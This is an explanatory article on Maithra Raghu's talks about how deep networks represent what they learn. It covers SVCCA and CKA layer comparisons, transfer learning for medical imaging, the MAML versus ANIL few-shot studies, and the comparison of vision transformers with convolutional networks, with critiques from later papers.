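# Maithra Raghu's Public Talks on How Deep Networks Represent What They Learn

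## The 2018 talk: comparing hidden layers to see how networks learn

Maithra Raghu is a machine-learning researcher who co-founded and runs Samaya AI, which builds AI agents for financial work. She studied mathematics at Cambridge and completed a PhD at Cornell in 2020 under Jon Kleinberg. From 2015 to 2022 she was a research scientist at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. Her research was about how deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most current AI, represent what they learn.

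Raghu's homepage, *Maithra Raghu*, lists twelve venues for invited talks up to December 2020, but there is little public documentation of her talks. A 2018 talk at MIT has an abstract. O'Reilly's *Maithra Raghu* (2019) and RAAIS's *Maithra Raghu* (2020) are organisers' announcements, and NYU's *Insights from Deep Representations for Machine Learning Systems and Human Collaborations* (2020) gives little more than a title, a room and a date. Recordings include her thesis defence and Masters of Scale's *What finance gets wrong about AI*, a 33-minute podcast episode. An abstract shows what Raghu meant to cover but very little of the evidence, which has to come from the papers behind the talks, most of which she wrote with colleagues.

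### Why neurons do not line up

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of many simple units called neurons, and each neuron outputs one number for each input, its activation. The pattern of activations across a layer is that layer's representation of the input.

If two networks have the same design and learn from the same photographs but start from different random settings, the seventeenth neuron in one need not do the same thing as the seventeenth neuron in the other. Shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change a network's output. One network may also spread over several neurons what another concentrates in one. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA* (Raghu, 2017) gives a small example using two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The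 two most active neurons in one network had no clear counterpart among the two most active in the other.

She got around this by describing each neuron by its responses. If a network is given 50 images, each neuron produces 50 numbers, which form its activation vector. Neurons from two networks given the same images have vectors of the same length, so a researcher can compare them entry by entry, whatever order the neurons are in. A layer is then represented by the space that its neurons' vectors span.

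Raghu gave the 2018 talk for Rising Stars, an MIT programme for early-career researchers in electrical engineering and computer science. In the abstract, *Insights from Deep Representations with Healthcare Applications* (2018), she called for understanding networks through "a combination of systematic experiments and theory", and presented SVCCA, a tool for comparing layers with each other, across training and between networks. She listed its results: stable and unstable parts of a representation, a way to compress networks, how quickly layers settle, and a difference between networks that generalise and those that memorise. The rest of the abstract covers noisy healthcare data and reinforcement learning.

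### From activations to a single score

SVCCA stands for singular vector canonical correlation analysis. As Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, set it out, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Feed the same *n* inputs to both networks and record the activations of the two layers in tables X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Shift every column so that its average is zero.
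2. Apply singular value decomposition to each table. This finds the directions (weighted combinations of neurons) along which the activations vary most. Keep enough of them to account for 99% of the variance and drop the rest, which the team took to be mostly noise.
3. Apply canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to what remains. CCA looks for the combination of X's columns and the combination of Y's columns that correlate most strongly:

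$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,s}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw,\ Ys)$$

It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the pairs already found, and so on.

4. Average the correlations, where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of directions kept in the two layers:

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{1}{\min(m_1, m_2)} \sum_i \rho_i$$

The team justified the second step with a hypothetical example. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layers B and C have 200 each, 50 of which match A. The other 150 are noise in B and useful information in C. CCA alone gives the same result for A–B and A–C. Applying singular value decomposition first distinguishes them by removing the noise from B. However, the average in step 4 is still 1 in both cases, because it divides by the size of the smaller layer. The two comparisons differ only in how many directions remain after step 2.

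Much later work uses a different score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought to the problem. For each network they tabulate how alike every pair of *inputs* looks, and then compare the two tables. With dot products as the measure of likeness this reduces to linear CKA:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\ \lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

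Here the double bars with an F mean: square every entry, add them up, take the root.

A tiny example separates the two measures. One layer has two neurons with activations a₁ and a₂, uncorrelated and each with variance 1. The other layer has b₁ = 10·a₁ and b₂ = a₂. CCA can rescale freely, so it pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, finds a correlation of 1 both times, and averages to 1. For linear CKA (the number of inputs cancels) the sum is

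$$\frac{10^2 + 1^2}{\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\ \sqrt{100^2+1^2}} = \frac{101}{141.4} \approx 0.71$$

CCA ignores how strongly a layer expresses each direction. CKA ignores rotations of the whole space and changes in overall scale (multiplying both neurons by ten leaves the score at 1), but stretching one direction relative to another changes the score. CKA can also miss changes in a weak direction because the strong direction dominates its score. Replacing b₂ with pure noise lowers the CCA average from 1 to 0.5, but lowers CKA only from 0.714 to 0.707.

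Which behaviour is right depends on whether the scale of a direction is part of the representation. Raghu and colleagues argued that it is not, since the next layer can undo any reversible linear mixing by adjusting its weights. Kornblith and colleagues replied that scale matters in training, because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns first along the directions of largest variance, and networks from different random starts end up sharing those directions. Their reply seems right about networks in training, but it is weaker for a finished network, where the next layer can cancel the rescaling.

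### What the comparisons found

Raghu and colleagues trained two image networks on CIFAR-10: a convolutional network, whose layers apply the same small filters across the whole picture, and a residual network, which adds shortcuts that carry signals past some layers. At several points in training, they compared every layer with every layer of the finished network. Layers near the input reached their final form early and higher layers did so later, though the very top layers did not follow this pattern.

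This led them to a method they named Freeze Training. In a convolutional network with L layers, layer *l* stops updating after a fraction *l*/L of the run. In the residual network, whole blocks of layers freeze in the same way. Frozen layers need no further gradient calculations, so training takes less computation. Accuracy on unseen images also appeared to improve in curves averaged over ten runs. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small dataset and are weak evidence about anything larger.

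Later work has supported the observation. *Which Layer is Learning Faster*, a systematic study, calls the tendency "Layer Convergence Bias" and attributes it to shallow layers reaching flatter minima, where the error changes gradually and gradients stay steady. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) used CKA to track layers in five models from Pythia, an open family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. The five ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) cites CKA work on Pythia as a replication of the 2017 result, but its own measure showed that in models of up to 410 million parameters, only the first two layers converged before training ended. Deeper layers were progressively further from their final state. *Layer by Layer* (2025) also found that the earliest layers barely changed after an initial phase,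 while the middle layers changed most. These findings probably weaken the case for freezing layers on a fixed schedule more than they weaken the observation behind it, since a layer that is still changing at the end of training is a poor candidate for freezing halfway through.

The abstract also mentions convergence per "sequence step", which concerns recurrent networks, models that read a text one token at a time and carry a hidden state from one step to the next. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) saw the same bottom-up order over training in recurrent language models on two text collections. But when they compared the hidden state at each of 20 steps within a passage with the state at the last step, they found little similarity until late in the sequence, even with CCA.

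**Layers can be compressed.** In a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, Raghu and colleagues kept only the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest. Without any retraining, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512 neurons. When they instead kept random neurons or the most active ones, they needed far more than 25 to reach the same accuracy. Keeping 100 neurons could not match the accuracy of the top 20 directions, so each direction must draw on five or more neurons on average.

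This can be used to shrink a network by inserting a narrow bottleneck. Before a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the bottleneck projects that input onto *k* chosen directions out of *n*, which cuts parameters and computation to roughly *k*/*n*. The team shrank five consecutive top layers to 0.35 of their size with hardly any loss. This is a much smaller reduction than 25 out of 512, but it applied to five layers at once.

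Morcos and colleagues gave a reason why so much was dispensable. Many of the CCA correlations between a layer and its final state kept changing long after the network's performance had levelled off, while directions that stabilised early stayed stable. They interpreted the stable directions as signal and the changing ones as noise, and replaced SVCCA's plain average with one that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activations. In a synthetic test with a known signal buried in noise, this projection-weighted CCA held up better than SVCCA, which did better than the plain average alone.

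**Networks that generalise end up more alike.** A network can fit a training set with scrambled labels, but only by memorising it. Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with the same set of scrambled labels, until every network made almost no errors on its training data. They then measured the projection-weighted distance between each pair of networks, layer by layer. In early layers, all the networks were about equally similar. In later layers, the generalising networks were clearly closer to each other than the memorising networks were, though still well apart. The memorising networks were as far from one another as from the generalising networks, even though they had learned the same wrong answers.

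The same paper reports a correlation of −0.96 between CCA distance and test accuracy across groups of networks with different widths. The team suggested that distance might predict accuracy without a held-out test. This looks too hopeful, because wider networks were both more accurate and more alike, so width alone could produce the correlation. In another experiment, 200 networks with the same design but different learning rates fell into five distinct clusters, although many of the networks had similar test accuracy.

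*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, provides a partial check on the memorisation result. The researchers trained groups of networks with different shares of random labels and tested whether each measure scored pairs within a group as more alike than pairs from different groups. For ResNet18, an image network, SVCCA and CKA both scored a perfect 1.00, while projection-weighted CCA scored 0.81. For the language model BERT, the scores were 0.64, 0.59 and 0.27. So memorising does change the representation, at least in images. But a perfect score also implies that the memorising networks resembled each other more than they resembled the rest, which is not what the 2018 experiment found. The benchmark used only the last hidden layer, a different network and different data, any of which might explain the difference.

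### How far to trust the scores

The main objection to CCA came from a short theorem by Kornblith and colleagues. They proved that any score that ignores reversible linear mixing, as CCA does, becomes meaningless once a layer has at least as many independent neurons as there are inputs. With *n* inputs, each neuron's activation vector is a list of *n* numbers. A layer with *n* independent neurons can produce any such list as a weighted sum, so CCA will always find a perfect match.

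Convolutional layers can easily have more neurons than there are images in the dataset. A layer with 64 filters on a 32-by-32 picture has 65,536 neurons if each position counts separately, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. SVCCA's truncation step only partly helps with this problem.

This undoes less of the 2018 talk than one might fear. When Raghu and colleagues compared a layer with the same layer later in training, they treated each position in the picture as an extra data point, which gave them few neurons and many data points. Morcos and colleagues averaged each filter over the picture, so the memorisation experiment had at most 512 neurons per layer. The theorem does affect comparisons between different convolutional layers, where the 2017 method counted every position as a neuron.

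A practical test gave stronger evidence against SVCCA. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different random starts and checked whether each layer's closest match in another copy was the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA matched the layers correctly 99.3% of the time. SVCCA did so 9.9% or 15.1% of the time, depending on the averaging method, and projection-weighted CCA 11.1%, which is about what guessing would give. Every measure passed on Transformers, the design behind today's language models. Still, the results made it hard to defend the earlier suggestion, based partly on SVCCA, that the middle layers of separately trained networks have little in common. Raghu commented on a draft of the CKA paper and later used the method herself. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), which she wrote with Vinay Ramasesh and Ethan Dyer, uses CKA,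 and Kornblith became her co-author on several papers, including a 2021 comparison of vision transformers with convolutional networks.

Researchers have since made many criticisms of CKA. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), Davari, Horoi and colleagues reported that in many cases they could easily alter a representation to change its CKA score without changing the model's behaviour, and they urged caution. Noise can also hide a match between networks. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives an upper bound on CKA of order √(k/P) when one network carries strong irrelevant noise, where *k* is the number of signal dimensions and P is the number of inputs.

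*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating neurons is enough to drive linear CKA towards zero. In the two-neuron example, suppose one layer holds ten copies of a₁ and one of a₂, while the other holds one copy of a₁ and ten of a₂. Both layers contain exactly the same information and CCA still gives 1, but CKA gives 0.20.

Errors that overstate similarity are perhaps more worrying, since they look like discoveries. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) proposes a debiased version of CKA, because the standard measure drifts towards 1, even for random data, when neurons outnumber inputs. CKA was supposed to fix a very similar fault. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) lists CKA's bias among known problems and adds that recording only some of a layer's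 neurons distorts both SVCCA and CKA.

The broadest comparison so far is *ReSi*, in which Klabunde and colleagues evaluated 24 measures using six tests, 14 network designs and seven datasets. No measure won overall. CKA came first for language models, eighth for images and eleventh for graph data. SVCCA did not stand out anywhere, and the CCA family generally did worse than measures based on aligning the two spaces or comparing inputs. The little-used Jaccard similarity, which checks whether an input has the same nearest neighbours in both representations, did best for images. Rankings also flipped between networks. Projection-weighted CCA scored 1.00 for BERT on the test of whether similarity falls with distance between layers, but 0.11 for ResNet18, where CKA scored 0.87. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which uses *ReSi* to test new measures, calls their performance "very task-dependent".

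*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) points out that most of these methods can measure how alike two models are but can't show what makes them alike. Some researchers have responded by making narrower claims. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares nearest neighbours across different language models and finds that layers at similar depths resemble each other. It claims only that some properties of the activations follow this pattern, not that its measure is the "correct" one.

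## The 2020 talk on transfer and few-shot learning: what is reused

Comparing layers can also show how much of what a network has learned carries over to a new task. This was the subject of Raghu's 2020 talk at the Research and Applied AI Summit (RAAIS), scheduled for live online broadcast on 26 June. Air Street Press' *10 talks on building AI-first products and new AI research* lists it among the talks recorded live at the summit. In their profile of Raghu, the organisers said she would present her latest work on representations, "in particular, few-shot learning and transfer learning". *Insight-Driven Machine Learning Design with Human Expert Collaborations* (Raghu, 2020), the abstract of a talk at an Nvidia conference that year, describes tools for analysing hidden layers that also inform "algorithms for efficiently training these systems".

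The profile names no papers, but Raghu co-wrote one on each subject in 2019. In transfer learning, a network is trained first on one large dataset (pretraining) and then on the task of interest (fine-tuning). In few-shot learning, a network must learn a new task from a few labelled examples. Both papers are about whether a network that does well on a new task is reusing features (the patterns its neurons already respond to) or learning new ones.

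### Pretraining on photographs for medical images

By 2019, researchers working on medical images usually started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. It was not obvious why this should help, since a typical ImageNet photograph has one clear subject, while diabetic eye disease can show up as tiny red dots in a large picture of the retina.

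In *Transfusion* (2019), Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues tested transfer learning from ImageNet on about 250,000 retinal photographs graded for diabetic retinopathy and 223,000 chest X-rays labelled for five conditions. They used two standard ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and Inception-v3, and four small convolutional networks of their own, the CBR family, which had four or five layers each. They trained every network three times from random weights and three times from ImageNet weights.

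For the retinal images, the score was the AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random patient who needs referral above a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives 50%. The last column shows how often each network's top five predictions included the right ImageNet class.

| Network | Weights (millions) | AUC, random start | AUC, ImageNet start | ImageNet top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
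| ResNet50 | 23.6 | 96.4% | 96.7% | 92.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 22.9 | 96.6% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 | 96.2% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| CBR-LargeW | 8.4 | 95.8% | 95.8% | 75.1% |
| CBR-Small | 2.1 | 95.7% | 95.8% | 67.6% |
| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 | 95.8% | 95.8% | 73.5% |

Pretraining added at most 0.3 points, and a network with a twentieth of ResNet50's weights came within a point of it.

The X-ray results, reported for ResNet50 and the four small networks, were more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. For consolidation, a sign of pneumonia, four of the five networks did worse with pretraining. For edema, all five did better with it, and two of the small networks gained almost five points, much more than the variation between runs.

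The team also cut the retinal training set to 5,000 images. ResNet50 then scored 92.2% from random weights and 94.6% from ImageNet weights, while CBR-LargeT rose only from 93.6% to 93.9%. ResNet50's gain from pretraining shrank to 0.4 points with 50,000 images and 0.1 with 100,000. They concluded that pretraining mainly helps networks that are too large for the data. But the pretrained ResNet50 still had the highest score at 5,000 images, so it was the right choice for a dataset of that size.

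### Separating features from well-scaled weights

Pretraining made training faster even where it barely raised the final score. The network may have been reusing what it learned from photographs, but the speedup could also come from the sizes of the pretrained weights, which suit training. Weights that are too large or too small can make signals grow or shrink as they pass from layer to layer.

To separate the two explanations, Raghu and colleagues took the mean and variance of each layer's pretrained weights and drew every new weight independently from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance:

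$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(\tilde{\mu},\ \tilde{\sigma}^2)$$

This keeps the scale of the weights but destroys every learned pattern. Networks that started this way still trained faster than networks with ordinary random weights. On 10,000 retinal images, ResNet50 scored 93.3% when it started from ordinary random weights, 94.4% from the rescaled ones and 94.8% from the pretrained ones, so matching the scale alone closed nearly three-quarters of the gap.

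They then copied pretrained weights into only the lowest layers and randomised the rest, which they called weight transfusion. Copying just the first layer of ResNet50 gave the largest single speed-up. Filling that layer with Gabor filters (striped edge detectors generated from a formula) instead of ImageNet weights worked equally well. They also kept the pretrained lower part of ResNet50, halved the number of channels in the rest, and matched full transfer in both speed and score.

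CCA comparisons of each layer before and after fine-tuning agreed with this. Pretrained networks stayed clearly closer to their starting point than randomly initialized ones only in the lowest two layers or blocks. The comparison with random initialization is essential because the first layer of ResNet50 changed little in training even from random weights. A layer may stay near its starting point because the network is very large for the task, so a small change doesn't show whether the starting point was useful.

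In an experiment reported in the appendix, the team froze the lower layers and trained only those above them. ImageNet features did much better than random ones on the retinal images, though the advantage was smaller on X-rays. ImageNet features therefore do carry information that is useful for retinal images, but a network that can learn from 250,000 of those images gains little from reusing them.

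### MAML and the two loops

The few-shot paper is about Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), a method that Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017. MAML uses two training loops to find starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks quickly. A task might be to tell five kinds of object apart after seeing one labelled picture of each, which researchers call "5-way 1-shot".

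1. The inner loop starts from the shared weights θ and takes a few gradient steps on the labelled examples S of one task *b*, with step size α:

$$\theta^{(b)}_m = \theta^{(b)}_{m-1} - \alpha\,\nabla L_{S_b}\big(\theta^{(b)}_{m-1}\big), \qquad \theta^{(b)}_0 = \theta$$

2. The outer loop measures the error of the adapted weights on further examples Z from the same tasks, and adjusts the shared weights, with step size η, to reduce the total:

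$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \sum_b L_{Z_b}\big(\theta^{(b)}_m\big)$$

The next round starts from the updated θ, not from any task's adapted weights. At test time, the model adapts to a new task using only the inner loop.

This could work for two reasons. The shared weights might be a starting point from which a few steps can substantially change the network for each task (rapid learning), or they might already contain features good enough for all the tasks (feature reuse). In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tried to distinguish between these explanations. Maithra Raghu shared first authorship with Aniruddh Raghu of MIT.

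The final layer, or head, has to change for every task because its first output may stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next. The dispute is about the body, which here consists of four convolutional layers.

The team first trained networks with ordinary MAML, then froze the body at test time so that only the head adapted. On MiniImageNet, a few-shot benchmark of photographs, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. They described this as hardly any change, which is fair for the 0.6-point drop with one example but slightly understates the 2.1-point drop with five.

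They also compared each layer before and after normal adaptation. CCA similarity was above 0.9 throughout the body and below 0.5 for the head, and CKA gave the same pattern. The body scores were already high a third of the way through training. These scores are weak evidence by themselves, given what *Transfusion* found about layers that barely change, and because ten small gradient steps may not change any network much.

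ANIL ("Almost No Inner Loop") restricts the inner loop to the head during training as well as testing, so only the outer loop updates the body. NIL ("No Inner Loop") trains the network with ANIL, then discards the head at test time and labels each picture by how closely its features match those of the labelled examples. The table gives accuracy on MiniImageNet and on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters.

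| Benchmark | MAML | ANIL | NIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 93.7% | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | 96.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| MiniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | 46.9% | 46.7% | 48.0% |
| MiniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot | 63.1% | 61.5% | 62.2% |

ANIL was on average 1.7 times as fast as MAML per training step and 4.1 times as fast at test time. It also did at least as well as MAML on three reinforcement-learning tasks, in which a system learns from rewards. An ANIL network and a MAML network were about as similar to each other as two MAML networks were, with an average CKA score of 0.83 in both cases.

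The best evidence that performance depends on the features themselves comes from applying the NIL procedure to bodies trained in other ways. With one MiniImageNet example per class, a body trained with ANIL reached 48.0% accuracy, one trained on ordinary classification 39.7%, and an untrained one 32.9%. Training on all the tasks at once, without a task-specific head, gave 26.5%, worse than no training. So the head can be removed at test time but seems to matter a good deal during training.

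### Why the two answers differ

Reuse adds little to the final score in the medical study but accounts for nearly all of it in the few-shot study. In both studies, however, the layers near the input change least, and a procedure that needs less computation does about as well as the standard one.

The disagreement probably comes from the set-ups. On MiniImageNet, a few-shot network gets 5 to 25 labelled photographs and ten gradient steps. That is very little to build new features from, and the photographs resemble those it trained on. A retinal network gets a full training run on 250,000 images that look nothing like ImageNet. The *Transfusion* results on smaller datasets fit this explanation, since pretraining helped ResNet50 more when there were fewer images.

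Raghu and colleagues acknowledged that they had mainly used standard benchmarks. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes a later method, BOIL, that does the reverse of ANIL by freezing the head in the inner loop, which forces the body to change for each task. BOIL outperformed both MAML and ANIL when the new tasks came from a different domain. Feature reuse may therefore explain MAML's success on familiar kinds of images, but it may not be the best way to handle unfamiliar ones.

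### Does the medical result still hold?

*Understanding Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (Raghu and Zhang, 2019), a blog post on the *Transfusion* paper, concludes that transfer learning "does not significantly affect performance on medical imaging tasks". Later work supports this for conventional convolutional networks on some very large datasets, but not for medical imaging in general.

Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, repeated the comparison on five datasets of between 3,662 and 327,680 images, with five runs per setting. They started from random weights, random weights with the pretrained scale, and pretrained weights. For ResNet50 on the public chest X-ray collection that Raghu's team had used, the AUCs were 0.796, 0.794 and 0.800, in that order, closely matching the 2019 result. On about 25,000 photographs of skin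 lesions, the dataset closest to ImageNet, recall (the share of true cases found) was 0.664, 0.635 and 0.795. The whole benefit there came from the features, since scale alone did slightly worse than ordinary random weights. Matsoukas and colleagues called the 2019 finding "an isolated case" involving a large dataset far from ImageNet. They also found that vision transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images, gained from pretrained features on every dataset.

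The two studies are harder to reconcile on small retinal datasets. With 3,662 retinopathy images, Matsoukas and colleagues found that scale accounted for almost none of ResNet50's gain from pretraining. Agreement with the correct grades was 0.845 from random weights, 0.848 with the pretrained scale and 0.888 with the pretrained weights. In *Transfusion*, scale recovered most of the gain at 10,000 images. The datasets and scores differ, and *Transfusion* doesn't report the spread between runs for that figure, so the 2022 result is probably more reliable.

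Even large retinal datasets may not make pretraining redundant. In *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025) used 143,669 images to train networks to assign one of five retinopathy grades. Pretrained networks averaged 67.1% accuracy, and randomly initialized ones averaged 48.7%. The two averages cover different sets of networks, but pretraining also raised the accuracy of a single compact transformer, SwinV2-tiny, from 55.6% to 69.6%. On 114,381 glaucoma images, a modern convolutional network gained 7.5 points from pretraining. These results seriously challenge any general claim that large datasets make pretraining redundant, but they don't directly test *Transfusion*, which used older networks and an easier grading task. The 2025 study also trained with a single random seed and reported the best validation accuracy instead of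 results on a separate test set.

The most careful recent comparison is *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet?* by Kršul, Vičević and colleagues (2026). They trained five convolutional networks, including ResNet50 and Inception-v3, on chest CT scans, brain MRI scans and X-rays of fractures, with ten runs per combination. ImageNet weights beat random weights by a statistically significant margin in all 15 comparisons. For ResNet50, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.52 to 0.91 on chest CT, from 0.92 to 0.99 on brain MRI and from 0.91 to 0.93 on fractures.

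These datasets had only 944 to 6,000 images, so the results don't bear on the 2019 finding about large datasets. They count against the view that, with few images, pretraining mainly helps large networks. MobileNetV3-Large, the smallest of the five, rose from 0.13 to 0.66 on chest CT with pretraining. Some of these gaps are probably inflated, because every network used the same learning rate and training stopped after five passes through the data without improvement. When trained from random weights, MobileNetV3-Large did no better than guessing on chest CT, which looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of what pretraining adds. Neither Kršul and colleagues nor Matsoukas and colleagues tested networks as shallow as the CBR family, so the 2019 claim about very small, simple networks is still largely untested.

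Pretraining on medical images often works no better than pretraining on ImageNet, even though ImageNet's images are very different from medical ones. Kršul and colleagues also tried two collections of radiology images, and ImageNet still gave the best average score in 12 of the 15 combinations. *From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) reports that medical pretraining does better only when its images closely match those of the final task.

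Whether useful reuse is confined to the lowest layers also depends on the data. On small datasets, Matsoukas and colleagues found that convolutional networks gained a little from pretrained weights at every depth. In *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks* (2026), networks that outlined organs and tumours in CT scans kept much of their pretrained representation in the low and middle layers and changed most near the top. *Learning Features, Not Layouts* (2026) links higher CKA scores in the middle layers to larger gains from pretraining, but presents the scores as a correlate of the gain, not as proof of reuse. This caution is justified because the scores compare pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch, which can also become alike by learning the same features from the medical images.

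## The 2021 and 2022 talks: how networks see, learn and forget

By 2021 Raghu was speaking about two newer questions: whether image networks with different designs represent pictures differently, and what happens inside a network when it loses a skill. *How Neural Networks See, Learn and Forget* (Raghu, 2021) is the abstract of an online lunch seminar that New York University scheduled for 1 December. In it she suggested that Transformers' recent success in computer vision might come from "key differences in their learned visual representations". The rest of the talk was to cover transfer learning and catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets much worse at an earlier task when it trains on a later one.

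Raghu reused the title *How Neural Networks See, Learn and Forget* for an invited talk in 2022 at a pretraining workshop at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The later abstract adds pretraining and scale as separate topics. It also lists "similarities and differences" between Transformers and convolutional networks, while the first abstract listed only differences. Both abstracts mention new remedies for forgetting but don't name any.

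Two months before the seminar, Jay Shah, a PhD student at Arizona State University, interviewed Raghu for a podcast. Metacast's *Learning the internals of Machine Learning systems and tips for PhD* (2021) lists the questions but not her answers. Shah asked when a vision transformer would be a good choice, where convolutional networks still had a clear advantage, and why vision transformers beat residual networks (ResNets) only on larger datasets. He also asked about small medical datasets and whether deep networks can reason. The notes to his five-minute clip *CNNs & ViTs (Vision Transfomers)* (2021) link to a detailed comparison of the two architectures that Raghu and four Google colleagues had released that August.

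### Vision transformers and convolutional networks, layer by layer

A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first, so its early layers respond only to small regions. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. In every block, an attention layer updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own set of weights. The standard design also has a class token, which represents no patch and which the network uses to produce its final answer.

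*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared four vision transformers with two ResNets, which are convolutional networks. Most of the networks were trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of about 300 million images. The paper computed CKA between every pair of layers within each network. The ResNets divided into stages, with low scores between early and late layers. The vision transformers were much more uniform, and even their early and late layers were clearly similar.

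The team also compared layers across the two designs, counting every intermediate step as a layer. Roughly the lowest 60 layers in ResNet50 matched the lowest 25 or so in ViT-B/32, a mid-sized transformer with patches 32 pixels wide. The last third of the transformer's layers did not match any part of the ResNet well. Raghu and colleagues thought this was because those layers mainly work on the class token, which a ResNet doesn't have.

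One possible reason for the early difference is how far across the picture each layer can reach. For each attention head, the team measured the average distance between a patch and the patches it drew on:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{ij}\,\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert$$

Here N is the number of patches, *p* is a patch's position in pixels, and *a*ᵢⱼ is the weight that patch *i* gives to patch *j*. A head in which every patch gave all its weight to itself would score zero. In averages over 5,000 images, the lowest layers had both local and global heads, while every head in the highest layers was global. The team then sorted the heads in the first block from most local to most global and compared groups of them with the early ResNet layers. Similarity fell steadily as the distance grew, so the global heads seem to compute different features.

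This measurement is also relevant to Shah's question about data. The team found that two large transformers trained only on ImageNet had not learned to attend locally in their lower layers, and that these models performed much worse. Transformers have to learn locality from examples, whereas convolutional networks have it built in. The evidence is only a correlation, since a large network trained on too little data can have several problems at once.

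Facebook AI's *Better computer vision models by combining Transformers and convolutional neural networks* comes closer to a causal test. It describes ConViT, a transformer with a soft preference for nearby patches. One version with 48 million weights scored 82.2%, slightly above the 81.8% of a standard transformer with 86 million. The improvement was largest when training data were limited, as one would expect if lacking that preference were part of the problem.

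### Skip connections, location and dataset size

Both designs have skip connections, which add a layer's input *z* to its output *f(z)*. Raghu and colleagues measured the ratio ‖z‖/‖f(z)‖, the size of what passes through unchanged relative to what the layer adds. It was much higher in the vision transformer than in ResNet50, which largely explains why the transformer's layers are so uniform. For example, if a layer adds a vector a quarter as long as its input and at right angles to it, the sum still has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the input.

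The ratio also changed abruptly halfway up the transformer. In the first half, the class token mostly passed through the skip connections, while the layers changed the patch tokens more. In the second half, this reversed. To check that skip connections produced the uniformity, the team trained transformers without them in one block. Layers before that block then had very little similarity to layers after it, and accuracy dropped by 4% when the block was in the middle.

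Tasks such as object detection require a network to locate objects as well as name them. The team compared single tokens from the last block with patches of the original image. In the vision transformer, interior tokens were most similar to the patch in their own position, and edge tokens also resembled other edge patches. The corresponding ResNet features were similar to a broad area of the image.

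However, this difference comes partly from how the networks classify images, not from attention alone. A ResNet averages over all positions before classifying an image. When Raghu and colleagues trained a vision transformer to do the same, it preserved location much less clearly. Its individual tokens became more useful for classifying the whole image, presumably because each now carried global information.

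When a model was trained on only 3% of JFT-300M (a figure caption gives 10%), its lower layers were very similar to those of a model trained on the full dataset, but the upper layers needed far more data, especially in the larger transformer. The team also trained simple linear classifiers on the hidden layers, using ten labelled ImageNet images per class. For large transformers, classifiers on the middle layers scored about 30 percentage points higher when the model was pretrained on JFT-300M than when it was pretrained on ImageNet alone.

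Network size can also change the pattern. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets of different widths and depths and found that the largest developed a "block structure", a long run of layers with nearly identical representations according to CKA. The block depended on network size relative to the amount of training data, since narrower networks also developed one when the team reduced the training set. Within a block, a single direction accounted for most of the variance and passed from layer to layer. Linear classifiers improved little from one layer of the block to the next, and the team could delete some of the layers with little loss of accuracy. When they retrained the same design from a different random start, the block's representation was very different.

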